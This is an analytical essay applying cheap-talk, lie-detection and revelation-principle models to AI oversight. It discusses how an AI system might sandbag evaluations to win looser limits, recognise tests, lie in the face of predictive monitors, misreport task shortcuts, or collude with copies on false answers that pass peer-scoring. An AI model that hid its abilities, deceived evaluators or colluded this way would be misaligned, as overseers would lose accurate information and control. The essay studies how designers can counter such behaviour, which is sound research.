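An accusation that the detector doesn't flag is more convincing than it would be without a detector. The prosecutor therefore lies more often, until the unflagged accusations again cover 300 innocent defendants as well as the 300 guilty ones. At a detection rate of four sevenths, or about 57 per cent, he is lying about every innocent defendant. Convictions fall and the judge's verdicts improve only above this rate. At 80 per cent, she is right in 833 cases instead of 700.

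At that rate the prosecutor also calls more than half of the guilty defendants innocent, but the judge still convicts them. If the detector flags such a statement, the flag proves guilt. If it doesn't, the judge can't tell the guilty defendant from the innocent people whom the prosecutor truthfully calls innocent. The prosecutor makes sure that half of the people in this unflagged group are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them all.

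These results depend on the sender's commitment. In Dziuda and Salas's 2018 model, which Min and Ederer contrast with theirs, a sender who can't commit lies less when detection improves. Min and Ederer also consider a commitment that holds only some of the time. If both the commitment and the detector are weak, improving the detector benefits both the sender and the receiver, because it makes some of what the sender says believable. In other cases with partial commitment, improving the detector can harm the receiver.

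A detector can achieve much more when the two sides partly agree. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that a sender without commitment may reveal everything even though the detector misses more than half of all lies. In the budget example, suppose the detector catches one lie in twenty, and the director responds to a flagged claim by granting either 0 or 1, whichever is further from the figure claimed. The department head's loss from honesty is 0.01. If she exaggerates by 0.1, she gets exactly what she wants when the lie goes unflagged, but her loss is at least 0.25 when it is flagged, so her expected loss is at least 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Other lies also do worse than honesty, so she reports the exact figure.

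This outcome is fragile. If the department head never lies, the director never sees a flag, and nothing tests his belief that a flagged claim calls for such an extreme response. If the detector sometimes flagged true claims by mistake, every flag would be a false alarm, so he would have no reason to act on flags and she could start exaggerating again. Min and Ederer find that their main results still hold when there are false alarms, but in their model the sender does lie, so a flag remains informative.

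Checking may also cost the receiver something. In Sadakane and Tam (2022), *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, the sender wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible, and the receiver decides whether to pay for an inspection. In the best equilibrium for the receiver, senders with the highest values state them precisely, senders with the lowest values make the same claims, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders with values in between make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects.

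### Which assumptions fit AI systems

The models differ most on commitment, and in one respect AI systems fit the persuasion model better than people do. A developer can fix a program's policy for answering before the program sees a particular case, and a receiver can test it on many cases with known answers. The developer would then be the persuader, since it chooses the policy. A company that designs its own safety evaluation and has to publish the result is in much the same position as the prosecutor. However, the receiver must also know the policy, and testing doesn't reveal it if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, cites studies of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as reasons to treat an AI system's aims and abilities as private information.

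It is less clear that an AI system has stable aims. Crawford and Sobel's sender always wants 0.1 more, whereas one added sentence changed Claude Fable 5's answer to Newcomb's problem. Flattery, which Bengio and colleagues mention as a current fault of language models, is also a bias without a fixed direction, because it depends on what the user already believes. However, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports systematic differences in how models forecast. A receiver could measure and correct for such a tendency if it stayed the same when the stakes changed.

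Even a stable bias may be unknown. The finance director can interpret "low" and "high" only because he knows that the bias is 0.1. If it were 0.3, he would learn nothing from the department head's words, and if he couldn't tell which bias he faced, he would not know how much to believe. Tian cites recent work that doesn't assume a known bias, including Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 paper on delegating to an AI system of unknown alignment and Dworczak and Smolin's 2026 paper on advice from a source that may be misaligned. An unknown bias seems a better starting point for AI systems than one both sides know exactly.

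Cheap talk also assumes that any sender can send any message. Tian describes a 2026 model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a capable system can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse. A system that solves a hard problem shows it has the ability, but one that fails may be either unable or unwilling. Claims of ability can therefore be checkable even when claims of inability are cheap talk.

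An AI model that developers have trained to avoid false statements might resemble a sender whose payoff falls when it lies. In earlier models by Kartik and others, which Min and Ederer summarize, the payoff falls further for bigger lies, and most senders exaggerate, but only to a limited extent. *Truth and Deception* (2026) compares penalties for lying with penalties for deception. This difference matters for AI because a system can mislead people with literally true statements, and the detectors in Min and Ederer's model flag only literal falsehoods.

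All these models assume that the sender anticipates how the receiver will interpret each message. A language model may not reason this way, but training could still produce the same behaviour. If some messages lead people to give higher ratings, training on those ratings makes the messages more common. The equilibrium might then describe the result of training, as long as the receivers also have time to adapt. Receivers who keep trusting a message after its meaning has changed will do worse than the models predict.

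A lie detector for AI systems might also work by prediction. In the models above, a lie causes the flag. Suppose instead that a monitor examines the system before it answers and raises a flag if it predicts a lie, and that the receiver responds to a flag by choosing 0 whatever the system then says. Suppose also that the true value is 0.5, the system's preferred action is 0.6, and the monitor flags one lie in twenty and no honest answers. Under EDT, lying has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018, compared with 0.01 for honesty, so EDT recommends honesty. CDT treats the flag as already settled. Lying reduces the loss by 0.01 if there is no flag and doesn't change it if there is one, so CDT recommends lying. Whether such a monitor deters lies depends on how the system treats evidence about a forecast it can no longer influence.

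## The revelation principle when decisions rest on predicted reports

In the budget example, the finance director waits for the department head's message and then grants whatever suits him best. He could instead announce in advance a rule for turning claims into budgets, which economists call a mechanism. According to the revelation principle, a designer looking for the best mechanism need only consider those that ask people for the truth and give them an incentive to tell it. The proof assumes that a different report would have led to a different outcome. If the designer acts on a forecast of the report, the outcome is settled before the agent reports, and whether the proof still works depends on which decision theory the agent follows.

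### The principle and its proof

An agent's type is its private information, such as the budget a department needs. In a direct mechanism, each agent only reports its type. The mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. The revelation principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcomes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, a few years before he and William Harper published their version of causal decision theory. Several economists then extended it independently, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

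Suppose the finance director announces that he will grant 0.1 less than the department head claims, and that she may claim any number. She wants 0.1 more than she needs, so she claims 0.2 more than she needs. If she needs 0.3, she claims 0.5 and gets 0.4. The director could get the same result by asking what she needs, adding the 0.2 she would have added, and then subtracting 0.1 as before. She can now say 0.3 and get the 0.4 she wants, so she has no reason to lie.

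The general proof works in the same way.

1. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria. In that equilibrium, an agent of type t sends the message m(t).
2. The designer builds a new mechanism that asks for the agent's type. If the agent reports type s, the designer works out m(s) and puts it through the old mechanism.
3. Suppose an agent of type t could gain by reporting s. It could then have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(s) instead of m(t).
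4. But m(t) was its best message, so it can't gain by lying in the new mechanism. Everyone reports truthfully, and the outcomes are the same as before.

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains the revelation principle using a trusted mediator who carries out each person's strategy for him. Anyone who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by lying to himself when carrying out his own best strategy.

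The principle is useful because nobody can list every possible negotiation, auction or questionnaire, but a designer can write down the conditions under which people do best by being honest. Myerson gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator might propose trading at the midpoint of the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 and admits it gets $10 half the time and $50 the other half, an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he sells for $90 half the time and averages $45, so he will lie.

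To make honesty pay, the mediator has to let some good trades fail. Among plans that treat the two traders alike, the best one sets the price at $80 or $20 when exactly one trader reports the tougher value, and lets that trade go ahead with probability 5/6. The seller with a value of $0 then averages

honest: 1/2 × 5/6 × $20 + 1/2 × $50 = $33.33

lying: 1/2 × 5/6 × $80 = $33.33.

Reporting honestly now does just as well as the best lie, but achieving this means that a mutually beneficial trade fails in one case out of twelve. By the revelation principle, no other bargaining rules could do better, because a direct mechanism could reproduce their result.

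### Commitment and the choice of equilibrium

The designer must be able to commit. Once the department head has truthfully said that she needs 0.3, the director would rather grant 0.3 than the 0.4 he promised. If she expected him to break his promise, she would exaggerate, and they would be back to cheap talk. Suppose he commits to granting 0.1 more than her stated need, up to a maximum of 0.9. She still has no reason to lie, and his average loss falls to about 0.0087, from 0.031 when she can only say "low" or "high" and he decides afterwards. A company that publishes rules for deploying its AI systems makes a weaker commitment, because it can rewrite the rules.

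The proof also concerns one equilibrium at a time. A direct mechanism reproduces the equilibrium the designer has in mind, but it may have others that she would dislike. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two agents, each of type 0 or 1. The designer asks both for their types and wants the truth. Each agent loses 1 if exactly one of them lies, and nothing otherwise. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying, since an agent who told the truth while the other lied would lose 1.

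Whitmeyer then adds a third message for each agent. He chooses the payoffs so that sending it is better than lying, and so that telling the truth is better still once nobody lies. Honesty is now the only equilibrium, so nobody sends the third message. But this mechanism offers three messages for two types, so it isn't direct, and no direct mechanism can guarantee the designer the same result. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. He calls it a "principle of optimism". In some settings, a designer who can pay and charge agents freely doesn't need this optimism, because she can get as close as she likes to the desired result with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest.

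The revelation principle can also fail when an agent's "type" leaves out some of what the agent knows. Whitmeyer considers a designer who doesn't know how common each type is, although the agents do. The designer may do better by letting a well-informed agent choose the outcome than by asking all the agents for their types. The principle applies again if she asks them for everything they know, including how common the types are, but she still has to assume that they will play the equilibrium she likes best.

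### Limits on who can imitate whom

Step 3 of the proof also assumes that an agent of type t can send the message m(s). That is reasonable for a claim about a budget but not for an exam, since a candidate who can't do algebra can't pass for one who can. As *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) explains, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont found in 1986 a necessary and sufficient condition for the revelation principle to hold when agents can make only some of the possible reports. Their Nested Range Condition requires that if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

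Suppose, for example, that college applicants are weak, medium or strong, and that each can exaggerate by at most one grade. All of them want to get in, but the college wants only the medium and strong ones. If it admits applicants who present themselves as medium, weak applicants will do so and get in. If it admits only those who present themselves as strong, medium applicants will exaggerate and get in, but weak ones can't exaggerate enough to join them. The college then admits exactly the students it wants, but only because the medium ones lie. No mechanism in which everyone is honest can achieve this, because it would have to admit applicants who present themselves as medium, and weak applicants would then present themselves that way too.

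The college can fix this simply by setting the bar one grade too high, but in general there may be no quick way to find the best rule. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the search is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even if there are only two outcomes and every type has the same preferences, as in the college example. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows.

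### AI systems that can hide abilities but not fake them

An AI system can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't fake success on a test beyond its abilities. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, base their theory on this asymmetry. In their model, a system's type includes its aims, the actions it can take and the information it has. Green and Laffont's condition holds because a system that can imitate a weaker one can also imitate anything the weaker one can imitate.

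In the setting Bergemann and colleagues study, agents also act after they report. The designer therefore needs obedience as well as honesty, and must deter a system from lying and disobeying together, by posing as harmless and then taking a dangerous action. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Whatever a designer can achieve with any single round of communication, she can also achieve by asking the system for its type, recommending an action, and attaching rewards or prohibitions to its actions so that honesty and obedience are best for it. They require only that honesty and obedience be an equilibrium, so Whitmeyer's point about optimism applies to their result as well.

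A "report" in this theory can be anything the designer observes before deployment and uses to decide what the system may do, such as an evaluation score, an interview or a track record. The theory doesn't require the system to understand what the report is for. If developers retrain systems whenever they detect misbehaviour, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind they don't detect, whether or not any system planned it.

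Bergemann and colleagues apply the theory to a problem much like the finance director's. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the system knows it but the designer doesn't. The system prefers a somewhat higher action, and the difference, b, is its bias. The designer can cap the actions she permits. The best cap is 1 − b, or no cap if the system can't reach that level.

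Suppose the designer faces one of two systems, each equally likely. The less capable one can take actions up to 0.8, and the more capable one up to 1. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The designer knows which bias goes with which level of ability, but not which system she has. Their formulas give these results.

| | Best cap for the less capable system | Best cap for the more capable system | What the designer can achieve |
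|---|---|---|---|
| The more capable system has the larger bias | 0.8 | 0.6 | one cap of about 0.71 for both |
| The more capable system has the smaller bias | 0.6 | 0.9 | both of the best caps |

If greater ability comes with greater bias, testing doesn't help the designer. She would like to restrict the more capable system more tightly, but it would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. She can do no better than set the same cap for both systems. If greater ability comes with less bias, testing lets her do as well as if she had known the system's ability from the start. The more capable system gains nothing by hiding its ability, and the less capable one would like the looser cap but can't pass the test. When bias is greatest at intermediate levels of ability, the best policy sets the same cap for a range of systems and relaxes it for those that demonstrate very high ability.

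A test of ability reveals something about aims here only because the designer already knows how the two are related. In another of their examples, all systems are equally capable and differ only in bias, so any system can claim to have any bias. People disagree about whether real systems become more or less biased as they become more capable, and a designer who guessed wrong would relax the cap for exactly the systems she should restrict.

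### A bonus for predicted honesty

All these results assume that the report affects the outcome. Two invented cases show what changes when the designer acts on a prediction of the report instead. In both, the predictor is right with probability r whatever the system reports, and the system accepts that this probability applies to it.

In one case, the designer pays a bonus of 100 beforehand if the predictor forecasts an honest report. Lying gains the system 10, perhaps because the lie pleases a user. The system doesn't see whether the bonus has arrived until after it has reported. The evidential values are

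V(honest) = r × 100

V(lie) = (1 − r) × 100 + 10.

This case is Newcomb's problem with prizes of 100 and 10. An EDT sender is honest when 200r > 110, or r > 0.55. Under CDT, let q be the system's credence that the predictor forecast honesty. Honesty is worth 100q and lying is worth 100q + 10, so a CDT sender lies however accurate the predictor is.

Now suppose the designer waits for the report, checks it, and pays the bonus if it passes. The check gives the right verdict with probability r. The expected value is still 100r for an honest report and 100(1 − r) + 10 for a lie. But the report now causes the verdict, so these values are the same under CDT as under EDT.

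| When the designer decides on the bonus | An EDT sender is honest if | A CDT sender is honest if |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report, on a forecast | r is above 0.55 | never |
| After the report, on a check | r is above 0.55 | r is above 0.55 |

A bonus of 100 is generous if the predictor or the check is good. For a bonus of B and a gain from lying of g, the condition is

r > 1/2 + g/(2B),

so with r = 0.9 and g = 10, any bonus above 12.5 is enough.

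The EDT sender's honesty depends on its not knowing whether it has received the bonus. If the system can see that the bonus is already in its account, its report provides no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT recommends lying too, just as it recommends taking both boxes when both are transparent. A designer who rewards predicted honesty therefore has to hide the reward until the system has reported. A system that follows functional decision theory would remain honest even if it saw the bonus, as long as the forecast depended on its decision function.

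Neal's simulation argument applies here too. A CDT sender should be honest if it cares about the real system's reward and has a credence above 1/11 that it is the predictor's copy of that system. A system that can't tell a test from real use is in much the same position. Bergemann and colleagues mention recent work on using this kind of uncertainty to discipline AI systems and screen out misaligned ones. This approach is less useful when systems can recognize tests.

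### Access for systems predicted to report that they are safe

In the other case, the designer wants to give access to safe systems and withhold it from unsafe ones. Access is worth 10 to either type, and r is 0.9. The designer grants access if the predictor forecasts that the system would report "safe". The report itself has no effect on access.

An unsafe EDT sender compares

report "safe": 0.9 × 10 = 9

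report "unsafe": 0.1 × 10 = 1,

and lies. An unsafe CDT sender values both reports at 10q, where q is its credence that the predictor forecast "safe". It is indifferent, so telling the truth is a weak equilibrium. The system can't do better by lying, but it wouldn't do worse either. If half of 1,000 systems are safe, the results are as follows.

| | Safe systems given access, out of 500 | Unsafe systems given access, out of 500 |
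|---|---|---|
| Forecast used, CDT senders who tell the truth | 450 | 50 |
| Forecast used, EDT senders | 450 | 450 |
| Designer asks, and grants access to all who report "safe" | 500 | 500 |

No direct mechanism that relies on reports alone can match the top row. Every system wants access, so if reporting "safe" led to access more often than reporting "unsafe", unsafe systems would also report "safe". An incentive-compatible direct mechanism must therefore give both types the same chance of access. With CDT senders, the designer can do better with forecasts than with any rule based only on reports.

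That advantage is fragile. If saying "safe" brought a benefit of just 0.01, an unsafe CDT sender would say it. The predictor would then forecast "safe" for 90 per cent of senders of each type, so the forecasts would no longer distinguish the types. If instead a later investigation always exposed false reports and liars faced a penalty of 0.01, a CDT sender would strictly prefer honesty, but an EDT sender would do so only if the penalty were above 8.

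So neither theory makes a system honest in general. Which one favours honesty depends on whether telling the truth or lying is better evidence of a favourable prediction. When there is a hidden bonus for predicted honesty, an EDT sender tells the truth and a CDT sender lies. When access depends on what the sender is predicted to say, the EDT sender lies and the CDT sender has no reason to.

### Where the proof breaks

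Step 3 of the proof fails in the access case. Under that step, an agent who gains by a false report in the new mechanism would also have gained by sending the matching message in the old one. Suppose that in the new mechanism the system reports its type and is granted access with probability 0.9 after "safe" and 0.1 after "unsafe". An unsafe CDT sender gains 8 by lying, because its report causes the outcome. In the old mechanism, it would have gained nothing by changing its message, because the forecast was already settled.

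The revelation principle holds for an EDT sender in this example. Changing the message from "unsafe" to "safe" raises the expected value from 1 to 9 in both mechanisms. The principle also holds for an EDT sender whenever the chance of each forecast depends only on the message, so that the message screens off the system's type from the forecast. The designer can then replace the predictor with a lottery. She asks for the system's type, works out what message that type would have sent, and holds a lottery with the same odds as the forecast would have had given that message. An EDT sender values every report exactly as it did before, so the rest of the proof still works.

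The condition resembles Neal's requirement that a chooser's act screen off everything else she knows from the correctness of the forecast, and it can fail in similar ways. Suppose the predictor detects something about the system's type as well as its message. Among systems that will report "safe", it forecasts that report for 90 per cent of the safe ones but only 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. An unsafe EDT sender then expects 0.5 from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so it is honest. No lottery based on reports alone can produce the same result. The bonus for predicted honesty also requires the predictor to know something about the system besides its message, because the report "safe" is honest from one system and a lie from another.

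In such cases, and for CDT senders in general, the designer has to treat the forecast as a separate signal of type. Economists already treat inspections this way. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) includes a proof in which chance determines an inspection's result separately from the agent's report, and the direct mechanism uses both. Here, the designer likewise asks the agent for its type and keeps the forecast as a signal. An agent of type t that falsely reports s then faces the outcome for m(s) combined with a signal whose odds still depend on t, just as it would have in the old mechanism, so step 3 holds again. Tian similarly distinguishes verification, which limits the reports an agent can make, from monitoring, which produces evidence about the agent. A forecast that a CDT sender can't influence is a form of monitoring.

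But this repair requires the signal to have the same odds for each type in the new mechanism as in the old one. A forecast of what a system will say distinguishes between types only if they say different things, and a new mechanism may change what they say. A test of the type itself, such as an examination of the system's internal workings, need not have this weakness.

### Testing the type and predicting the words

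The difference between the two kinds of signal matters for how a designer should use them. Suppose that a system must apply for access by reporting "safe", that applying costs it 5, and that it gets access, still worth 10, only if a signal agrees. Not applying is worth nothing. If the signal comes from a test that reads "safe" for 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, whatever they are going to report, the values of applying are

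safe system: 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4

unsafe system: 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −4.

A system applies if and only if it is safe. EDT and CDT agree, because a system that knows its own type learns nothing about the test result from its report.

If the signal is instead a 90 per cent accurate forecast of whether the system will report "safe", the arrangement is much less reliable. Applying is worth 4 to an unsafe EDT sender, so it applies. For an unsafe CDT sender, both applying and staying honest are stable choices. If it expects to apply, it should think the predictor probably foresaw this, which makes applying worth about 4. If it expects to stay honest, applying looks worth about −4. A safe CDT sender also has two stable choices, so it might never apply. In Whitmeyer's example, two agents could settle on the wrong equilibrium together, whereas here a single system can do so in response to a forecast of its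 own behaviour.

A designer usually doesn't know which theory a system follows, if either, and language models' answers about decision theory change with wording and training. This is a good reason to base rewards on checks of actual reports or on tests of type, because both theories then recommend the same thing.

Even a test of an agent's type can't always separate good types from bad ones. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who charges companies an entry fee and offers them licences whose value depends on how their AI models perform on a random sample of cases. The regulator wants companies with compliant models to enter and the others to stay away. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and a technical condition about borderline cases holds.

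Many reasonable rules fail this requirement. Suppose a model must be right at least 60 per cent of the time for each of two groups. One model is right 90 per cent of the time for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, and another has the reverse figures. Both fail, but a company that picks one of them at random for each case is right 70 per cent of the time for both groups and passes. The expected value of a licence to this company is the average of its values to two companies that each use one of the models alone. If the licence is worth more than the fee to the compliant company, it is also worth more than the fee to at least one of the other two. The regulator therefore has to let in a non-compliant company or keep out a compliant one.

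### Rewarding an honest report separately from the task

The condition r > 1/2 + g/(2B) suggests that a designer with an imperfect check can get honest reports by raising the bonus B or reducing g, the gain from lying. Suppose an AI model has taken a shortcut on a task and must report how it did the work. If admitting the shortcut lowers its reward for the task by 30 points, and an honest report earns a bonus of 20, the check would have to be right with a probability above 1/2 + 30/40, or 1.25, which is impossible. Even with a bonus of 100, the check would have to be right more than 65 per cent of the time.

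In 2025, OpenAI described a way of reducing g, which it calls "confessions". After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers its reward for the answer. This makes g zero in the formula, so honesty has the higher expected reward whenever the judge of the report is right more than half the time, however small the bonus. The judge reads the report after the model has written it, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

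The separation covers only the rewards given in training. If developers use confessions to decide which models to restrict or retrain, a model that takes this into account has something to lose by confessing, and g is above zero again. The judge also has to do better than chance on the kinds of misconduct that matter. If it regularly misses some violations, training will reward false reports about them. Finally, a model can honestly report only what it can recognize about its own behaviour. The revelation principle assumes that agents know their types, and a department head is more likely to know the department's budget than a language model is to know its reasons for an answer.

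A developer might also try to save time by acting on a prediction of what a model would confess, which would recreate the access case. If the developer restricted models that it expected to confess, an EDT sender would have a reason to deny everything, because denying would be evidence that the developer had predicted a denial. A CDT sender would reason that confessing could not cause the restriction, so even a small separate reward for honesty would make it confess.

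Bergemann and colleagues consider a method in which the designer asks several agents about each other and uses a proper scoring rule to score each agent's answers against the others' reports. This doesn't require a judge who can recognize the truth. If different types have different beliefs about the other agents, an agent does best by reporting as its true type. The designer can then add rewards that cancel out any gain from disobeying. Since rewards in training require few resources and have no upper limit, this could in theory produce any behaviour the agents are capable of.

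They present this as a benchmark, and it depends heavily on the agents' beliefs. Agents of different types would give the same answers if they expected the same things of the others, and we could not tell them apart by their scores. The method also ensures that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. A group of copies might settle on another, in which they all give the same false answers and score well because they agree. Confessions avoid this danger because the judge compares each report with what the model did, not with what other models say. This protection fails if the judge is itself a copy that shares the model's reasons for lying.
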